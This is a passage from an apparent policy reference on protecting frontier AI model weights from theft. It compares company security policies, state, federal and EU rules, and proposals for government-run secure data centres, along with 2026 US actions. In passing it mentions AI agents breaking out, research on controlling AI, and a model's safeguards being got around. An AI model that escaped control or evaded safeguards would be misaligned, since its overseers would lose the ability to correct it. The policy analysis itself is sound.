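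It is less clear when that moment arrives, because tests of how far open models lag in capability disagree. A company that chose the test most favorable to open models could claim the exemption half a year before one that chose the strictest test. Regulators would do better to compare models on each dangerous ability separately, since an average can hide a gap in hacking skill.

### The export rule that never took effect

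In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the US Commerce Department put export controls on the weights of some closed models for the first time. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights abroad, with exceptions for firms based in the United States or 18 allied countries. Companies would also have had to meet security standards for storing the weights abroad. The rule exempted open-weight models and closed models less capable than the best open ones.

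Rivalry between countries was a bigger reason for this rule than for any of the others. The department wanted to keep adversaries from using advanced models for military purposes, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, and to preserve the American lead. Neither reason depends on AGI being imminent, but the argument for preserving the lead is much stronger if a few months' advantage could be decisive.

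The Trump administration announced the repeal in May 2025, two days before companies would have had to comply. It said the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Both the rule and these objections were mostly about chips, so the repeal is poor evidence that officials had stopped worrying about stolen weights. In 2026 the government temporarily restricted foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including that of Anthropic's own employees.

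Requiring an export licence is also a weak defence against theft, because spies would ignore the requirement. The rule would have helped mainly by making companies store their weights securely when they sent them to data centres abroad.

### The bills before Congress

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three federal proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Those powers deal mainly with what a model might do while its owner or customers are running it, and blocking a model's release would not stop anyone from stealing it.

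The FRONTIER Act has the clearest link to theft. Under the July version, as summarised by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026), unauthorised access to weights, or their removal, is a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, whereas California requires that someone be hurt. The government would then learn of a quiet theft by a spy agency, if the company noticed it. The July version also gave a new official 180 days to set minimum requirements for companies' frameworks, which could have included a level of security. The revised version sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer.

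Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. This would not protect models that the company is still using internally. Waiting for approval could also delay a model's release, which would give a thief more time to use a stolen copy before the public has access to the model.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It is the proposal closest to the view that AGI will arrive soon, because limiting the speed of progress only makes sense if progress might become dangerously fast. It would reduce the gain from stealing a model that speeds up research if the thief's country had similar limits. If only American companies slowed down, a foreign thief would gain more.

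Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed. Even if Congress passed the bill today, someone who puts a 50% chance on AGI within two years, spread evenly as in the earlier table on lead times, should see a 41% chance that AGI arrives before those measures start. For someone who puts a 50% chance on AGI within ten years, the chance is 10%.

In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urged governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. Its reason was that defenders have a brief advantage before strong hacking abilities become widely available. This is Toner's adaptation buffer, and the argument assumes rapid progress in hacking but not AGI. A common rule would also suit OpenAI commercially, since its competitors would bear the same costs.

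### China's plans

Chinese officials have discussed using the country's national security law to charge people who steal or leak its AI technology, according to a Reuters report relayed in *China Weighs National Security Law Against AI Theft* (Zafar, 2026). This would apply an existing law to AI, so it may not involve a new one. Officials also met companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to discuss restricting access to their most advanced models.

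The talks came after Anthropic's demonstration of Mythos made Beijing worry about its own networks. They show that the Chinese government thinks some AI technology is worth protecting, but not that it expects AGI soon. The restrictions on access could matter more to American companies than the criminal charges. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best weights, criminals and small states would wait longer for a free substitute, and a stolen American model would keep its value longer.

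### Smaller developers, open models and old rules

Critics worry that security rules will protect large companies from competition. If security controls cost $20 million a year, they would take up 0.4% of a $5 billion research budget but 20% of a $100 million one. Legislators have mostly responded with size thresholds. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act used the same threshold as California, $500 million in revenue, according to ArcaMax. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the later bill, as saying that it focuses on a "handful of companies". Anthropic also wants regulators to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

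However, revenue is an imperfect proxy for danger. A company with billions from investors and no product to sell could build a frontier model and stay below a revenue threshold. Capability thresholds such as Google's avoid this problem, but they require testing the models, which a small developer might struggle to afford.

Another complaint is that inspections could expose secrets. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told the Washington Examiner that the June draft's audits and data-sharing rules could put trade secrets at risk (*The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). He has a point, since the chance of a leak from fifty inspectors who knew a secret would be 22%, the same as for the 50-person compartments in the previous calculation. But an inspector can check many security measures without seeing a training recipe, and can test a model's abilities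 without holding its weights. Companies could limit the danger by giving each inspector only part of the material, which Anthropic's policy allows for outside reviews of its risk reports.

Security rules put mostly indirect pressure on open-weight models. SB 53 protects unreleased weights, the European security duties end on publication, and the repealed export rule exempted open models. None of these rules forbids a company from publishing its weights, but the reasoning behind strict security is hard to reconcile with publishing the most dangerous models. Anthropic recommends that developers of such models show that theft of the weights would not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely. A developer that publishes the weights cannot make that argument, because anyone can download them. If a government made the recommendation law, it would in effect ban some open releases.

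Supporters of the recommendation can reply that it would affect only models with specific dangerous abilities, and that it is intended to ban publishing those models. People who prefer resilience would answer that such a ban works only if other countries also adopt it. A government can require companies to guard the weights they choose to keep private without settling this disagreement about open models.

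Rules based on a fixed compute threshold can also outlast the danger, because they keep applying to a model after open models have overtaken it. They also miss newer models that need less compute. The European exemption for models that are worse than open ones solves the first problem, and annual reviews like California's could help with the second. A security duty that ends when a substitute appears is much easier to defend to someone who expects gradual diffusion, because they expect a substitute within months.

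### The rules compared

The last column gives this reference's judgement of whether the stated reason would still hold for someone who doubts that AGI is near.

| Rule | Trigger | Level of protection | Stated reason | Does the reason need short timelines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, weapons and hacking | Substantial help with mass-casualty weapons or major cyberattacks | About SL2 | Misuse | No |
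| Google DeepMind, AI research | AI progress speeds up substantially, or AI can replace whole research teams | About SL3, then SL4 | A thief could quickly build stronger models | Not the rule itself, but early preparation does |
| Anthropic, current models | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3, against criminals, activists and corporate spies | Misuse | No |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI can replace its researchers, or progress doubles | About SL4, recommended for the industry but not promised | Balance of power, and all dangers arriving faster | Largely |
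| OpenAI | High or Critical ability in biology and chemistry, hacking or self-improvement | Stronger controls at High, and new ones for Astra in 2026 | Misuse, agents breaking out, and progress too fast to oversee | Only for self-improvement |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Whatever the company publishes | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | Similar to California's | No |
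| EU code of practice | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Against insiders and non-state outsiders at least | Misuse, manipulation and loss of control | No |
| US export rule (repealed) | Closed weights, at least 10²⁶ operations | Licences and secure storage abroad | Military rivalry, misuse and the American lead | Partly |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Largest developers of frontier models | No binding federal standard; reports of stolen weights in the July version | Catastrophic risk | No |
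| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Release of an advanced model | Government approval before release | Dangerous models | No |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Advanced models and rapid growth in capabilities | Evaluators inside companies, possible limits on pace | Dangerous models and the speed of progress | Partly |
| China's reported plans | Theft or leaks of Chinese AI technology | Criminal charges, possible limits on access | National security | No |

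## Proposals for government help in securing labs

Requiring a company by law to guard its weights doesn't give it the means to stop a foreign intelligence service. People who expect AGI soon therefore tend to want direct help from the government, and some want the government to take charge.

### What companies lack

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) make a detailed case for state involvement. They work at Gladstone AI, the consultancy whose judgement about Chinese spying is discussed in the chapter on known thefts. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including former special forces soldiers, intelligence officers and researchers at leading AI companies. Many of the sources are anonymous and the published version has long redactions, so readers have to take much of it on trust.

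A company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can. One senior researcher told Harris and Harris that well over half of the researchers at leading American AI companies were born abroad. Former intelligence officers described how China's security services pressure people through relatives in China, starting with small punishments such as restricting a relative's healthcare. An ordinary background check would probably miss this, and a company that dismissed someone on suspicion could face a lawsuit. Harris and Harris want an executive order that lets companies hire and dismiss people based on deeper checks.

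Companies also know little about who is planning to attack them, because much of what intelligence agencies learn is classified. Officials, in turn, lack information about unreleased American models, and The Cipher Brief warns that Chinese hackers could come to know more about them than American national security leaders do.

Data centres are vulnerable to sabotage as well as theft. A former special forces soldier told Harris and Harris that he could destroy a key part of one for under $20,000, and its head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. Harris and Harris argue that such an attack also helps thieves, because a company that loses its most secure site must either stop work or move its models to a less secure one. They add that this is true only in a race, because a company with time to spare can lock the weights away until it has repaired the site.

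Protecting the site against that attack would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, which any frontier company could afford without help. Supply chains are a much harder problem. ASPEED, a Taiwanese company, makes about 70% of the small chips that monitor servers' temperature and power. These chips keep working when the server is off and can read some of its most basic software, so a spy who tampered with them could get into the server. Data centres also contain Chinese electrical equipment, and some parts have no other supplier. Moving production to America or its allies would take years.

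The think tank Institute for Progress adds that companies have too little reason to spend enough on security. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the company's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security when its competitors don't also risks falling behind them.

None of these arguments requires AGI to be near, but short timelines make them urgent because of the long lead times described earlier. If progress were slow, companies could wait for chipmakers and builders to develop secure products for other customers.

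### From advice to a national project

The most ambitious proposal is in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop AGI. The table lists four proposals in order of how much control the government would gain:

| Proposal | Government's role | Cost | Timetable | Stated belief about AGI |
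|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Cipher Brief | Adviser to companies | No figure | Start immediately | No date, but stolen internal models could speed up Chinese research |
| IFP | Funds research, builds secure sites and tests defences | Tens of billions of dollars for full-scale sites | 2 to 3 years | No date, but the country should be able to reach SL5 if necessary |
| Harris and Harris | Supervises a joint project with companies | Well over $300 billion a year, partly from investors | SL4 in 1.5 to 2 years, with work on new sites starting within months | Superintelligence may come within years but is not certain |
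| The commission | Sponsors a race to AGI | No figure | No date | The United States must get there first |

The Cipher Brief proposes that intelligence agencies brief AI companies on threats, as they already do for operators of critical infrastructure. Security agencies would publish voluntary guidelines, much as US health officials do for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes. Companies would also set up a centre for warning each other about attacks. These measures would cost little and would help against criminals as well as states, so people who expect gradual diffusion have little reason to object. The warnings would be of limited use, however, to companies that can't buy secure chips.

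IFP proposes a national "sprint" towards SL5, coordinated by the White House. People who worked on RAND's study of weight security wrote the proposal, so it is not independent support for RAND's conclusions. Government agencies would fund tamper-resistant hardware, help companies find flaws in their software and develop ways to screen staff. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems by attacking them using unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. The government would first build small pilot sites that run finished models but don't train them. Full-scale sites would follow. Like the Energy Department's national laboratories, they would be owned by the government and run in partnership with companies.

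Like the SL5 Task Force, IFP wants to make SL5 available without requiring anyone to adopt it yet. Suppose the research and pilot sites cost $3 billion and the full-scale sites cost $30 billion. Building everything now would cost $33 billion. If there is a one in five chance that the country will need the full-scale sites, building the research and pilot sites now and the full-scale sites only if needed would cost $9 billion on average.

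Officials might recognise the need too late, since a data centre can take well over a year to build. The sprint might also be too slow. Even if it took only two years, someone who puts a 50% chance on AGI within two years should give it only a 50% chance of finishing before AGI arrives.

Harris and Harris want new data centres in remote parts of the country, with vetted staff and shielding against stray signals. The Energy Department would supervise the project, but companies would do the daily work, because most of the specialists they asked doubted that the government could run it well. Investors would pay for much of the AI development in return for a share of the profits. The government would pay for security, oversight and research on controlling AI. Its intelligence agencies would also disrupt Chinese AI projects, because the specialists thought defence alone would fail.

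The timetable depended on starting immediately. If companies had begun work on SL4 when the report came out in April 2025, they would have finished between October 2026 and April 2027. In December 2026, the leading companies were reportedly still at about SL3. Harris and Harris argue that the spending would be useful even if superintelligence were decades away, because there is already huge demand for data centres, chips and power. This argument supports spending on ordinary infrastructure, but not the extra cost of protecting it from foreign intelligence services.

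They also assume that China already knows every algorithmic secret of the American AI companies. If so, this would weaken their case somewhat, because Chinese companies were still months behind in 2026 even with those secrets. An undetected theft of weights would weaken it in the same way.

The commission said much less about how its project would work. One of its members, Michael Kuiken, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to sign contracts with AI companies and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that the commission gave no specific funding plans. The commission wanted to reach AGI first, but Harris and Harris's argument shows why speed alone could backfire. If China can copy whatever American companies build, faster American progress also speeds up China, so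 Harris and Harris would secure the research before accelerating it.

### What the US government did

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan, whose text is in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), supports open-weight models and identifies slow adoption by large organisations, rather than a lack of good models, as the main obstacle to benefiting from AI. It also calls for intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) welcomed the plan's proposals for high-security data centres and a centre for sharing information about threats. But IST, the institute that set up the SL5 Task Force, pointed out that the data centre standards were for the military and intelligence agencies, and that private AI companies needed the same protection.

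In 2025, OpenAI also took the weights of its o3 model to Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Such a site can protect its own copy much better than an ordinary company can. But the transfer did not protect the copies OpenAI kept, and a thief needs only the least protected copy. OpenAI was also already selling access to o3, so the model had little of the special value of a model kept for internal use.

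An April 2026 White House memorandum dealt with distillation. Measures against distillation mainly involve checking customers and monitoring traffic, so they do little to protect weights.

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, he had rejected a stronger draft on 21 May, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns.

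The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) does not require any company to protect its weights. It mentions theft only in a general statement of policy about protecting American intellectual property from adversaries. Its specific terms on cybersecurity and insider risk apply to the government's access to companies' models.

Under the order, companies can choose to give the government access to a powerful model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, using classified tests of hacking ability. A model that greatly sped up AI research but was poor at hacking would not qualify, though both abilities depend heavily on programming. If the review delayed a release by a month, the thief in the earlier example would have exclusive use of the model for six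 months instead of five.

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that, at the government's request, OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. The government allowed a wider launch in July.

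In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary reviews but did not publish it. According to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, outsiders still did not know in October which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The framework may contain rules on protecting weights, but the public cannot check.

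| Measure | Main reason | Effect on the security of weights | Does the reason depend on AGI being near? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Competition with China and slow adoption | Data centre standards for the military and intelligence agencies, and sharing of threat information | No |
| o3 at Los Alamos (2025) | Government use of the model | Protects one copy | No |
| Memorandum (April 2026) | Distillation | Little, since distillers don't need the weights | No |
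| Executive order (June 2026) | Mythos's hacking skills | No duty on companies | No |
| Export controls on Mythos and Fable (June 2026) | Security fears about released models | Restricted who could use the models | No |
| Framework for reviews (August 2026) | Carrying out the executive order | Unknown | Unknown |

### How much influence the AGI argument had

Harris and Harris cite Aschenbrenner's essay and the commission's recommendation as signs of a growing demand for government involvement in AI. That demand existed, but its effect on what the government did is hard to find. Google's and Anthropic's policies reserve the strongest protection for models that automate research, but none of the government's published measures did so, and none created an AGI project.

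The timing also suggests another cause, the announcement of Mythos. Aschenbrenner published his warning two years before the executive order, while Anthropic announced Mythos only two months before it. The order determines which models qualify by their hacking ability, which is what made Mythos alarming. A person could support every part of the order without expecting AGI soon.

People with short timelines may still have had some indirect influence. Officials who need a policy quickly often use ideas that others have already worked out, and those who worried about AGI had spent years thinking about pre-release testing and secure data centres. If officials used that work, it influenced which measures the government chose, but not when it acted or which danger it addressed.

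### Concentrated power

Harris and Harris make one of the best arguments against their own project. If the project succeeded, a group kept small by the need for strict secrecy would control the most powerful technology ever built. They fear that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

Harris and Harris propose setting up checks on the project before they are needed. Several people would have to approve major decisions, as with some uses of nuclear weapons, and elected officials would have ultimate authority. Overseers would speak directly to researchers rather than relying on managers' accounts. Researchers who reported problems would have legal protection, and the project could halt development. Harris and Harris admit that nobody has experience designing such a system. They also point out that leaving AI to companies doesn't remove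 the danger, because automated research could let a few executives control a company's most advanced work.

The events of June 2026 are more immediate evidence of how a government might use such power. The administration's order had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing, but Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6 amounted to it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* criticised the action against Fable as arbitrary. The administration apparently acted because Amazon reported that someone had got around the model's safeguards, and it did not base the action on formal testing or agreed thresholds. The Brennan Center (2026) thought the ban on foreign users might preview how the administration would regulate AI.

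The order's legal basis was also doubtful. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the order relies on broad presidential discretion and is an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking. According to an essay in the Harvard Law Review, the export-control category that would have covered model weights was part of the rule the administration repealed in 2025.

Secret standards would make abuse hard to detect. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, imagines a president letting his own party use a new model before an election while denying it to the other party. It still accepts that a government may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions but require public disclosure and court review.

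### Dependence on the government

A company that relies on the government for clearances, threat warnings and secure buildings gives officials more ways to pressure it. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows why this matters. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted assurances the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

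The courts have disagreed about whether this was lawful. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) explains that an appeals court accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A court in California found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeals court's reasoning also gives officials a motive, unrelated to Chinese spies, to keep models on government computers and out of their developers' control.

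Supporters of a partnership could reply that the government can help without gaining this kind of power. Companies could run the centre for sharing information about threats themselves, and an agency that publishes security advice need not have any say over contracts or releases. This argument is convincing for The Cipher Brief's proposal but less so for IFP's full-scale sites, where the government would own the buildings in which companies ran their most valuable models.

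### Secrecy and openness

Arnold wants the government to treat the most dangerous models, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. He has also written books about the harm of excessive government secrecy, and he would leave low-risk models unregulated. This tiered system would protect most open research if officials kept the top tier small, but he would define that tier by abilities such as strategic planning and autonomous decision-making, which ordinary commercial models are increasingly likely to have.

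Strict vetting could also drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on. Harris and Harris recognise this and want to expand a programme that helps national laboratories employ foreigners. But they also describe Chinese pressure on people of Chinese origin, including some American citizens. A vetting system that treated ancestry as a warning sign would be unjust to thousands of people who have done nothing wrong, and the United States would probably lose some of its best researchers.

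### What the state should do if AI spreads gradually

Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience implies that governments should put most of their effort into protecting likely victims of AI misuse rather than AI companies. Much of the June order fits this approach. It directs agencies to strengthen the government's networks and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, sometimes including advanced AI models. It also creates a clearinghouse where the government and companies find software flaws and distribute fixes.

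These measures compete with secure data centres for money. The $30 billion assumed earlier for full-scale sites would come to about $5 million for each of the roughly 6,000 US hospitals. Someone who expects a rival to match any stolen model within months would probably rather spend the money on the hospitals.

Supporters of gradual diffusion can also accept some government testing of new models. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warns that any power to block releases would pass to each new administration, which could use it for political ends. It prefers that companies voluntarily share new models with CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, a few weeks before release. This would give officials time to warn those at risk without requiring Congress to create new powers.

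The order does little about the main obstacle to resilience, which is a lack of money. It directs officials to find out whether existing grant programmes have funds for AI tools that detect software flaws, but provides no new funding. A small hospital that learns of a flaw through the clearinghouse will still need someone to install the fix.
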